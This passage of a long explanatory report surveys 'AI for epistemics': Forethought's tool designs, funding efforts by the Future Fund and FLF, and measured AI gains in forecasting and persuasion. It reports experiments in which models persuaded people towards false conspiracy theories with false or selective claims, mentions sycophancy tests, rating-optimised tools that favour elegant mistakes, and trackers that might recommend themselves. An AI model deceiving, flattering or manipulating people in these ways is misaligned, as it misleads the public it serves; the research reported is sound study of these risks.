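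The paper and its appendices don't fully answer this. Forethought's later work offers partial replies, such as choosing tools that help defenders more than attackers. In its essay on the good and bad effects of AI on epistemics, Forethought argues that it is hard to fake where a claim came from, and that it would still be an improvement if politicians had to replace blatant rhetoric with subtler language. MacAskill and Moorhouse want as many people as possible to have access to good AI advice, but not to dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon.

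Wide access probably works better for forecasts than for coordination. A forecaster that everyone has gives no one much of an advantage, but a planning tool that everyone has may help a conspiracy of ten people more than a public of ten million, because ten people can agree on a plan much faster. The claim that builders don't need anyone's permission also applies to conspirators. Supporters therefore have a strong reason to be selective about coordination tools and a weaker one for tools that trace claims.

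### The design sketches

Forethought then described particular tools in enough detail for someone to start building them. The overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, covers 19 technologies in four groups. They include "guardian angels" that warn people who are about to do something they might regret, and negotiators that use each side's confidential information to look for deals. The sketches are partly meant to inspire builders, and a fellowship has since supported some of them.

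Forethought published its sketches for collective epistemics on 25 December 2025. One of them, reliability tracking, would show people how often a public figure's past statements turned out to be right. Applied to an imaginary head of an AI company, it would work like this:

1. The tool collects her speeches, interviews and posts.
2. It takes a sample of dated claims and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
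3. A language model compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what she did and when.
4. The tool gives her a rating for each type of claim and looks for patterns. It might find that she is reliable about computer chips but usually promises new products too early.

Many of her claims will be vague, such as the claim that AI will "soon" do most office work. Forethought would average the score across plausible readings, much as the adjudicator in *Truthful AI* did. Forethought thanks Owain Evans, a lead author of *Truthful AI*, for his input.

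If the tool only counted correct predictions, people could also cheat by making obvious predictions or deleting their worst posts. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust. This might persuade more people to use the tool, but two users could then see opposite ratings of the same person, and each could keep their existing beliefs.

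Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is cheap if thousands of people read the result. It expects the harder problems to be getting people to care, earning their trust and avoiding lawsuits from those who score badly. People with poor ratings would also have a reason to attack the tool or launch a rival that rates them more favourably. Forethought therefore recommends publishing the method, and perhaps the individual judgements, so that others can check them. The first customers might be investors who trade on what companies say.

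Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI has cut hospital waiting times by 40 per cent:

1. The tool breaks the article into separate claims and labels each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows the sources. The newspaper cites a press release, which cites a company report, which cites a trial at one clinic. Where there is no citation, the tool estimates the likely source.
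3. It rates how far to trust each link. It notices that the company sells the software, and that a second newspaper, which seemed to confirm the story, was only repeating the first.
4. It saves the result in a public database, where others can endorse or dispute each link.
5. A reader who taps the claim sees a short summary and can follow the chain back to the clinic.

This could correct the common mistake of counting ten repetitions of a claim as ten pieces of evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the clinic ran a good trial. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that language models' errors could accumulate. If a model reads each link correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will read a chain of four links without error about 81 per cent of the time, and a chain of twenty about 36 per cent of the time.

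AI systems often don't reveal where their answers came from. The tool would treat such answers as weak sources, which would give developers a reason to make their systems' answers easier to trace. This incentive only works if enough people use the tool for a low rating to matter. The tool is also most useful when it covers a lot of material, so its builders would get little feedback at the start. Forethought suggests beginning with a part that is useful on its own, or with a large existing collection such as Wikipedia.

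### Would anyone use them?

Forethought expects that most people won't bother to look for such tools. Some would also be too expensive for individuals. Forethought estimates that checking everything a person reads for misleading rhetoric could take 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per hour of reading, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps much more. An AI-written note on a popular post might cost one to ten cents in total and serve thousands of readers.

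Forethought therefore hopes that social media companies and web browsers will build the tools into their products, or that experts will use them on everyone's behalf. Few people look at weather satellite data, but many get better forecasts because meteorologists use it. Forethought expects the largest benefit to come from changing what people are willing to say in public, since they will lie less if they expect lies to make them look bad.

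It contrasts two stable situations. When most people are honest, a lie is shocking and others will take the trouble to expose it, but when lying is common, one more lie attracts little attention. Imagine a company that would gain 10 by hiding a safety problem and has a 30 per cent chance of being found out. In the dishonest society, it would lose 20 if exposed, so its expected loss is 6 and it does better to lie. In the honest society, it would lose 60, so its expected loss is 18 and it does better to tell the truth.

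If a tracing tool doubles the chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying in the dishonest society rises to 12, which is more than the company gains from it. Lies should also become more shocking as they become rarer, which would raise the cost further and might keep companies honest even if the tool later became less effective. But the tool's effect depends on the public's reaction, which its builders don't control. If exposure cost the company only 5 because its supporters dismissed the tool as biased, the expected cost would be 3 and the company would go on lying.

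### Can good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves?

Finnveden had already suggested in his 2024 article for Forethought that bad judgement may not correct itself. Forethought's essay on good and bad effects argues that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves, and gives this as the main reason to start early. Its examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods led to more good methods, and cults that cut members off from relatives who might question the group.

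Forethought also describes two feedback loops specific to AI. Developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, so mistakes can pass from one generation to the next. Early AI systems also shape what customers expect. If people get used to assistants that flatter them, companies may find little demand for assistants that don't.

In the past, other forces have kept such trends in check. A regime that spreads lies needs people to help it, and fewer may be willing as the lies get worse. AI could replace these helpers. People also learn to distrust new kinds of deception, but AI may change the deceptions much faster than people can adapt.

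How much the starting point matters depends on the strength of these loops. Suppose a good tool improves public reasoning by one point. If each round of feedback multiplies the improvement by 1.2, it will be about 6 points after ten rounds, but if the multiplier is 0.8, it will be only about a tenth of a point. The essay argues that AI will raise this multiplier, but doesn't estimate it. Its historical examples don't help much, because they are cases where reinforcement is known to have happened, whereas many cults and propaganda campaigns failed. Forethought says it hasn't explored the area deeply, and suspects that AI could make reasoning more likely to become very bad than very good.

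Forethought thinks the people doing the deceiving might also become unable to tell what is true, because their own AI systems might learn from the same polluted information. Alternatively, they might keep good information for themselves and mislead everyone else indefinitely. Yang, Casper and 28 colleagues (2026) share Forethought's concern about AI's effect on public reasoning. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, they warn that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs.

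A commenter on Forethought's essay thought it paid too little attention to motivation. AI could do a lot of clerical work, such as tracing sources and gathering the best arguments on each side. But people who feel threatened often use beliefs to show loyalty to their group, and getting more of them to want the truth may be most of the task. Fakes weaken that motivation even when they fool nobody, because people correctly conclude that it's hard to tell what is real and stop trying. A tool that traces sources could make checking easy enough for some of them to start again, though it would probably help least with the claims they use to show loyalty.

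## Funders, fellowships and competitions

If 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk are to build AI tools, they will need funding. The Future Fund had already started paying for something similar in 2022. It opened that February, planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion (Future Fund, 2022). Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Will MacAskill, who later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, was on its four-person team.

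### The Future Fund

By the middle of 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It filed 21 of them, worth $8 million, under "Epistemic Institutions". These six all paid for ways of finding things out or judging them better, though the fund may not have filed all of them there:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
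| Swift Centre | $2 million | Expert forecasters who explain the reasons for their forecasts |
| Manifold Markets | $1 million | A prediction market that uses play money |
| Public Editor | $500,000 | Labelling misinformation and bad reasoning in news articles, using people and machine learning |
| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Collecting the views of academic experts in many fields |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $200,000 | Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates |

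Apollo applied through an open call. The other five grants came from "regrantors", more than 100 people to whom the fund had given budgets for making grants, which its staff checked quickly. Regrantors' grants for epistemic institutions totalled about $4 million, so the $5 million for Ought must have been counted in another category. This category was presumably AI, because the fund described Elicit as a contribution to research on how people can supervise AI systems.

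The fund classified its grant to Ought as safety research. Ought was the clearest example of AI for epistemics on the fund's list, but that field would not have a name for another two years. By the fund's own figures, AI received $20 million and epistemic institutions received $8 million. If Ought were counted under epistemic institutions, the totals would be $15 million and $13 million.

The fund's staff also chose 25 grants themselves, worth $73 million, and none of that money went to epistemic institutions. Regrantors and applicants were more interested in them. The staff had published a list of project ideas, which they thought had played a major role in shaping Apollo's surveys and a plan by Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, to forecast the statistics on the website Our World in Data.

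The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Regrantors had used less than a third of their $100 million by mid-June. The staff had planned to review the quality of the grants once the regranting trial ended that autumn, but the bankruptcy came just as the review was due. In an early assessment, they thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This shows that staff and regrantors had similar tastes, but it is little evidence of whether the projects worked.

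The collapse also ended a contest in which the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, ran a much smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes for six entries, partly so that people who had started writing for the first contest would publish their work. Such contests are a direct way for a funder to improve its beliefs without software. But a prize for changing the judges' minds rewards persuasion, and it may take decades to learn which entries were right.

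### Nine projects in eight hours

The next round of funding was much smaller. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and Elicit held a one-day hackathon. It apparently took place in early 2025, since one participant used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, about 40 people had roughly eight hours to build something, and three of the nine projects shared $10,000.

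Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber had prepared a list of ideas, *Hackathon categories*. It has tools that help people think, tools that help them make sense of what they read, and tests of AI systems' own epistemic habits. One of the suggested tests would measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear:

1. Ask a chatbot the same question several times, with different hints about what the user thinks.
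2. Have a second model score, from 0 to 10, how far the answers differ.
3. Publish the scores for all the main chatbots.

Another proposed test would count "microlies", with a blatant falsehood counting as one lie and a slightly misleading statement as a small fraction of one. This is close to the scoring in *Truthful AI*, which Cotton-Barratt also co-wrote. None of the nine teams built a test of this kind, although one participant wrote instructions to make GPT-4.5 argue back. The organisers weren't sure they had made good use of the list.

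One winning entry, by Panda Smith and Charlie George, searched published research for errors serious enough to justify retraction. They had a language model judge each paper by its reasoning, without clues such as who wrote it. Smith had expected to catch some bad papers but was surprised by how many there seemed to be. Austin Chen of Manifund was impressed that the pair ran the tool on 100 papers, because it is easy to build a demonstration around one or two cases that happen to work.

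However, a tool can flag many papers without finding many bad ones. In a made-up example, 20 papers in every 1,000 deserve retraction, and a tool catches 80 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag 16 bad papers and 49 good ones, so about three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. Such a tool could still save an editor a lot of reading, but it would be unfair to publish its results without a human check.

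The other two winners were Symphronesis, which highlights the passages of a LessWrong post that commenters dispute, and Squaretable, which helps a user compare options. Squaretable uses a language model to suggest relevant factors, weight them and score each option, then calculates the totals with ordinary arithmetic. Its creator didn't seem to think the model's suggestions were very good. Finnveden, who was there, thought it unfortunate that Symphronesis served LessWrong, which already had more of this kind of support than any other website.

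Two of the event's three prizes went to teams from Elicit, which was co-hosting. The organisers said they had hoped to discover more people from outside their own circle and saw no clear way for the projects to reach users. Chen told the participants that, apart from a few remote people, everyone who cared about the field might be in the room. Owain Evans and Ozzie Gooen were there too. Much the same people have appeared at each stage. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, for example, judged the wisdom essays in 2024, opened the hackathon and commented on a competition in 2026. This overlap has probably helped a small field move quickly, but it also means that few outsiders have judged the work.

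### The fellowship on AI for human reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps to start organisations working on beneficial AI, ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Each fellow received a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, advice from experts and access to a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. On its application page, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, FLF invited entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere in the world.

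FLF described the programme as somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would look for useful applications of AI, write plans for developing them and build prototypes. At the end, they would present their work to possible funders, including FLF, which might keep supporting a project or help turn it into an organisation.

In the announcement, FLF wrote that it thought the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk". This could refer to the fellowship itself or to AI for human reasoning in general, and it is much more plausible as a claim about the general field. Twelve weeks is long enough to build a prototype, but if Finnveden is right that a trustworthy reputation takes years, it would take years for the prototype to become a tool that a government would rely on in a crisis.

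FLF's reasons were similar to Forethought's, and it thought they applied whether AI took off suddenly or gradually. It also hoped that better tools would stop narrow cliques from exploiting less coordinated groups. That March, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had warned that coordination tools could help such cliques. The same software could help or hinder them, depending on who adopts it first, so FLF's choice of which prototypes to support after the fellowship may matter more than its choice of fellows.

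Someone apparently from FLF replied in the comments on a Forethought newsletter post that several of the projects have continued, some with FLF's support. They said FLF was considering more fellowships but was uncertain. They pointed to a website called Deep Future when asked about tools for scenario planning. They didn't say in the reply how many people use any of the tools.

The reader who had asked about the fellowship also wondered whether people would trust the underlying language models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that builders could fix some problems as they found them, and that tests of "epistemic virtue" would help. The reader agreed that testing was important, but was more worried that even if a model was perfectly fair, half of the people the projects hoped to reach would think it leaned left and the other half would think it leaned right. The reader therefore suggested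 building a separate model for all the projects, with all its training data open to inspection. Such a model would be very expensive and would probably lag behind the commercial ones. But fixing actual bias may do little to reduce perceived bias, which was the reader's main worry.

### Lab leaks, black holes and eggs

In June 2026 FLF announced a competition with about $200,000 in prizes. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) asked for ways to use AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge that other people can check and extend. Individual prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and entries were due on 19 July. One reader who wanted to take part complained that the deadline was too soon.

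Entrants had to show that their method could help people with three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, and whether eggs are good for you. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Physicists regard the black hole question as settled, so entrants had to show what that confidence depends on. Much of the work on eggs is deciding what the question means.

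The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows why FLF thinks there is a gap to fill. In early 2024 Peter Miller debated the question, with $100,000 at stake, against Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, which uses probabilities to analyse disputed factual questions. After more than 15 hours of argument, both judges decided that the virus had come from animals, not a laboratory. Yet six people who analysed the same evidence with Bayesian methods got answers up to 23 orders of magnitude apart. In such an analysis, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. If two people disagree by a factor of 100 about each of 12 pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their final odds will differ by a factor of 10²⁴. A reader who sees only the final odds can't tell which of the 12 disagreements matter.

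FLF divides the work into three layers. If the question is whether eggs are unhealthy, ingestion means extracting claims from the studies. Structure means recording how the claims and their sources are related, for instance that four articles warning about eggs all rely on one survey of what people remember eating. Assessment means deciding how much to believe and what to look up next. Deep-research tools already produce long reports on such questions, but each report is written for one user, and the next person has to start again. FLF wants the structure preserved so that later investigators can build on it.

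The *Judging Criteria* require an entry to help a thoughtful person more than the best commercial research tools do. They also penalise unsupported confidence and reward entries that show which evidence the conclusion depends on. This demanding standard guards against paying for something that the next commercial model would do anyway. FLF also planned to try the methods on other hard cases, so a team couldn't win with a polished website about a single topic, such as eggs. But the judges have no established answer on the origin of COVID-19 to check entries against. They can assess whether an argument is clear and fair to the evidence, but a persuasive entry could score well on both and still be wrong.

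FLF may be a customer as well as a funder. It hopes to use the tools in its own planning, where it thinks they could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. It also estimated a 75 per cent chance that the winner of a $50,000 prize would be offered more paid work. A winning team would therefore have at least one serious user, which the hackathon projects lacked. FLF does not appear to have announced any winners by early October 2026.

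### How much money is this?

| Funder | Date | Sum | What it asked for or funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | 2022 | $8 million in 21 grants | "Epistemic Institutions" |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $225,000 | "novel considerations" about AI timelines and risk |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | $25,000 | Essays on the "Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy" |
| Manifund and Elicit | Early 2025 | $10,000 | "better truthseeking mechanisms" |
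| FLF | 2025 | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow | "AI tools for coordination and epistemics" |
| FLF | 2026 | About $200,000 | "reliable, trustworthy knowledge bases" |

The prizes since 2023 add up to $460,000, about 6 per cent of what the Future Fund gave to epistemic institutions in a few months. FLF would have needed at least 150 fellows for its stipends to close the gap. The table leaves out private grants, commercial investment and earlier calls such as Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for work on truthful AI, so the true total is higher. Even so, these sums are small for work that might be decisive in averting existential risk.

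FLF's sister organisation, the Future of Life Institute, mainly does advocacy and grant-making. Longterm Wiki lists its annual expenses as $17.4 million, so the 2026 prize fund equals a little over 1 per cent of what the institute spends in a year. The wiki also lists a $665.8 million gift to the institute from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. He made the gift two years before he published his essay on d/acc, so it is weak evidence that he meant to fund info-defense.

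Low spending could be sensible if nobody yet knows which tools work. Stuhlmüller told the hackathon that the key challenge was to find evidence that a tool improves people's thinking and isn't just a fun interface with knobs. Most published verdicts on these projects are still judges' opinions. In a basic trial, a funder could pay 400 participants $50 each to work through a question, half of them with the tool and half with an ordinary chatbot. Those payments would total $20,000, less than half of FLF's top prize.

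Even informal testing can reveal problems that a demonstration hides. The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and truth-seeking, gives an example in *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*. When experts tried a tool meant to help people reflect by exposing them to views they disagree with, they instinctively set out to win the argument against it.

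## How gains in language models changed the proposals

In 2021, when Evans and colleagues proposed truthfulness standards, people could still answer almost any question better than AI. By September 2026, AI programs had won a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants and changed more minds than champion debaters. The proposals changed over the same years. Supporters of AI for epistemics used to worry about whether models were good enough, but Forethought now worries more about which tools people will trust.

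### Forecasting

Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened, so forecasting has the clearest record of improvement. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that works much as a diligent person would:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and searches news archives for each.
2. A cheaper model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest.
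3. Several models read the summaries, reason about them and give probabilities. The researchers had trained one of these models on examples of reasoning that beat the human crowd.
4. The system averages the probabilities, leaving out the extremes.

They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended, and the system could read only news from before the date of each simulated forecast. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

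| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50 per cent every time | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.208 |
| The full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Average of the system and the crowd | 0.146 |

The full system closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the crowd. It beat the crowd on a selected 22 per cent of forecasts, mostly early ones on which the crowd was unsure. On those forecasts, the system's Brier score was 0.240 and the crowd's was 0.247, where lower is better, so neither did much better than answering 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25.

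Tests on past events can also overstate a model's forecasting ability, because the outcome may have been in its training data or in a later article it retrieved by accident. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives an example from 2024. Another team's system scored slightly better than the human crowd on 177 past questions, but Halawi reported informally that the result didn't hold on different questions.

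*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The best models did worse than superforecasters when the test began, and a year later GPT-4.5 still trailed them by 0.101 to 0.081 (lower scores are better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and the estimate gets less reliable every month.

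Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, called the claim clickbait. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A program that copies the price will be about as accurate as the market, but it can't help with questions that have no market, such as those about a secret negotiation.

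Metaculus runs a fairer contest, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. If an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals), where p is the probability each team gave it, so a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the averages:

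| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Early 2026 | −1.3 |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did. By early 2026 this figure had risen to about 99 per cent, and chance could explain the remaining gap. But nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI might not overtake its professionals until mid-2027.

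On 5 September 2026 an AI program won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI programs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. One company now sells AI forecasts for a few dollars each, delivered in ten minutes, while a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. For short-range questions, these AI forecasts are close to the "ambient superforecasting" in Forethought's design sketches.

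A government considering a treaty needs a harder kind of forecast, such as how likely a rival is to cheat if the treaty allows inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct forecast that cheating is unlikely wouldn't show that inspections prevent it, because a rival that accepts inspections may never have planned to cheat. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

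Both people and AI have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In early summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. Such underestimates are a problem for Finnveden's case, which depends on people having accurate beliefs about AI.

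### Persuasion

Finnveden hoped that AI would be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. Early evidence was encouraging. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, the researchers attributed this partly to the model's knowledge of obscure versions of these theories and the arguments against them.

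The method also works on conspiracy theories about recent events, even though people have had less time to publish rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. A conversation with AI lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of facts.

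These experiments tested only whether AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
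|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, arguments for the truth were not clearly more persuasive on average than arguments against it. Instructing the model to be accurate gave the truth a large advantage, which supports the case for truthfulness standards. But even then, participants moved 4.6 points towards theories that were nearly all false. Few of the claims they heard were plainly untrue, so the model presumably persuaded them by choosing which facts to mention.

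Some details are more hopeful. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. A second conversation, in which AI corrected the false claims, more than reversed the harm, though in ordinary life nobody arranges a correction straight afterwards. Reported trust in AI also rose more among people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory than among those who had heard arguments against one.

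In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to emphasise facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to persuade. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. Barnes had imagined a company paying for 30 million conversations, so persuasion training may be far cheaper than she supposed. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

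A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for success. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted those views by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

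The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

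This weakens the hope that truth will win on its merits. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, truth will have an advantage only if developers build one in. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation may not matter much, but the daily companion that Barnes feared could keep renewing its influence.

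### Fact-checking and research

The conspiracy experiments also give some idea of how often a model makes factual errors. Even when standard GPT-4o was arguing against the theories, 4.5 per cent of its checkable claims were plainly false. It made about 13 such claims per conversation, which works out to roughly one falsehood every two conversations. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. But among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

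Costello and colleagues used another AI system with web access to check nearly 96,000 claims. Earlier research had found that this system agreed closely with human fact-checkers, and few research teams could have paid people to check that many claims. But if the two AI systems shared a mistaken belief, the check would have missed it.

AI research agents make other kinds of error. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, forecasting bots have mistaken open questions for settled ones and given near-certain answers, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but also says that agents can't always read web pages that people can.

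### When AI builds the tools

Forethought wrote *AI for AI for Epistemics* for a world in which AI does much of the research and engineering. The paper argues that model quality was the main obstacle to good tools two years earlier, and that a lack of effort to build those tools has since become a bigger one.

Metaculus' contests fit this account. In mid-2025, a simple bot that gave one prompt to a leading model came second out of 96. The best such bot came 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in early 2026, as more people built good software around the models. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that such software added 5 to 11 points to a bot's score, while better models added about 0.9 points a month, so the software was worth roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. But building it needn't take much effort, so the main shortage may be of people who try. In a survey of developers,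 time spent had almost no correlation with scores, although those who spent very little rarely won anything.

Forethought expects development effort to matter less, and computing power more, as AI takes over the work. The best tools might then belong to the richest companies and governments, which may not act in the public's interest. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives could test these tools publicly, which would cost less than building their own.

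Human judgement would also become slow relative to the rest of development. If AI can design and test a tool in a day, a month's wait for experts to rate its answers will seem very long. Forethought therefore recommends collecting some of the necessary data now, for example by recording researchers' internal discussions so that AI can later learn how they work through a problem.

For some tools, more computing power could make the answers worse. Suppose a tool for philosophers writes many explanations of consciousness and keeps the one that readers rate highest. One draft in 100 is a real advance, which readers rate 8 out of 10. One in 1,000 contains a mistake, but is so elegant that readers rate it 9. If the tool has enough computing power to write 10 drafts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing a mistaken draft of this kind. With 100 drafts the chance is about 10 per cent, and with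 5,000 it is about 99 per cent. The ratings rise with the number of drafts, so the developer thinks the tool is improving.

This is epistemic misalignment, and it is why conceptual research worries Forethought most. A forecasting tool is much less vulnerable, because it is scored on what happens, not on what readers like. But a forecast for 2060 has the same problem as the explanation of consciousness, because nobody can score it in time. Developers could replace the readers with AI judges, but they would need to know whether the judges' errors shrink or grow as each system trains the next. They could also look for a form of self-play that reliably leads towards the truth. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution.

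Misinformation trackers are more prone to trust lock-in than forecasting bots. Suppose a mediocre tracker comes with most web browsers. Its users don't know which falsehoods it misses, because they would need a better tracker to find them. If they ask it about a rival, it may recommend itself, either because its owner wants to keep them as users or because it has learned the same mistakes they make. Public scores make lock-in harder in forecasting, and they let Liang show that his bot was better than those of well-funded companies.

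Forethought wants some tools in use early, even if they aren't very good yet, because people need time to get used to them. It recognises that early use could cause the lock-in it fears, but argues that some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway. That is a good reason for careful developers to compete, but their tool could also be mediocre and hard to replace. Forethought also proposes letting outsiders audit the tools, which would help reveal hidden bias or careless methods but would help less where the auditors disagree about what is true.

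### Did better models change the proposals?

The table compares the main proposals since 2020 with what researchers had measured at about the same time.

| Date | Proposal | Assumption about AI | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Kokotajlo's and Barnes's warnings about persuasion | AI will become a powerful persuader | Early systems couldn't match professional debaters |
| 2021 | Gooen's case for automating decisions | Software might make most common decisions within about 30 years | No system came close to human forecasters in a competition the next year |
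| 2021 | *Truthful AI* | People can still judge most of what AI claims | The best model answered 58% of TruthfulQA truthfully, against 94% for people |
| 2023 | Buterin's info-defense | AI can trade in small prediction markets | GPT-4 forecast worse than the human crowd |
| 2024 | Finnveden's and Todd's articles | AI forecasting will soon be useful | Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd |
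| 2024 | Competition on wise AI | AI may become clever faster than it becomes wise | No agreed test of wisdom |
| March 2025 | *AI Tools for Existential Security* | Small teams can speed up useful tools | Bots scored −17.7 against professionals |
| Late 2025 | Forethought's first design sketches | Many tools are nearly feasible | Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters |
| 2026 | *AI for AI for Epistemics* | Current models can support many tools, and later ones will help build them | Bots scored −1.3 against professionals |

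In early proposals, Kokotajlo, Barnes and Gooen predicted abilities that AI didn't yet have, and Finnveden's first list appeared a month before Halawi's results. Measured progress influenced later work more directly. In August 2024, Finnveden's article for Forethought listed Halawi's paper and Metaculus's new bot contest among earlier work. Forethought also cites better models as a reason the main obstacle has changed.

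Another possible explanation is that the same few people, such as Finnveden, Cotton-Barratt and Shulman, kept developing their ideas. This helps explain why the proposals resemble one another, but not why they turned from certifying chatbots to building forecasters. Other researchers have raised some of the same worries. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, all at Google, warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that badly aligned AI could weaken people's own reasoning and cause "epistemic drift". This overlap doesn't show whether either group influenced the other.

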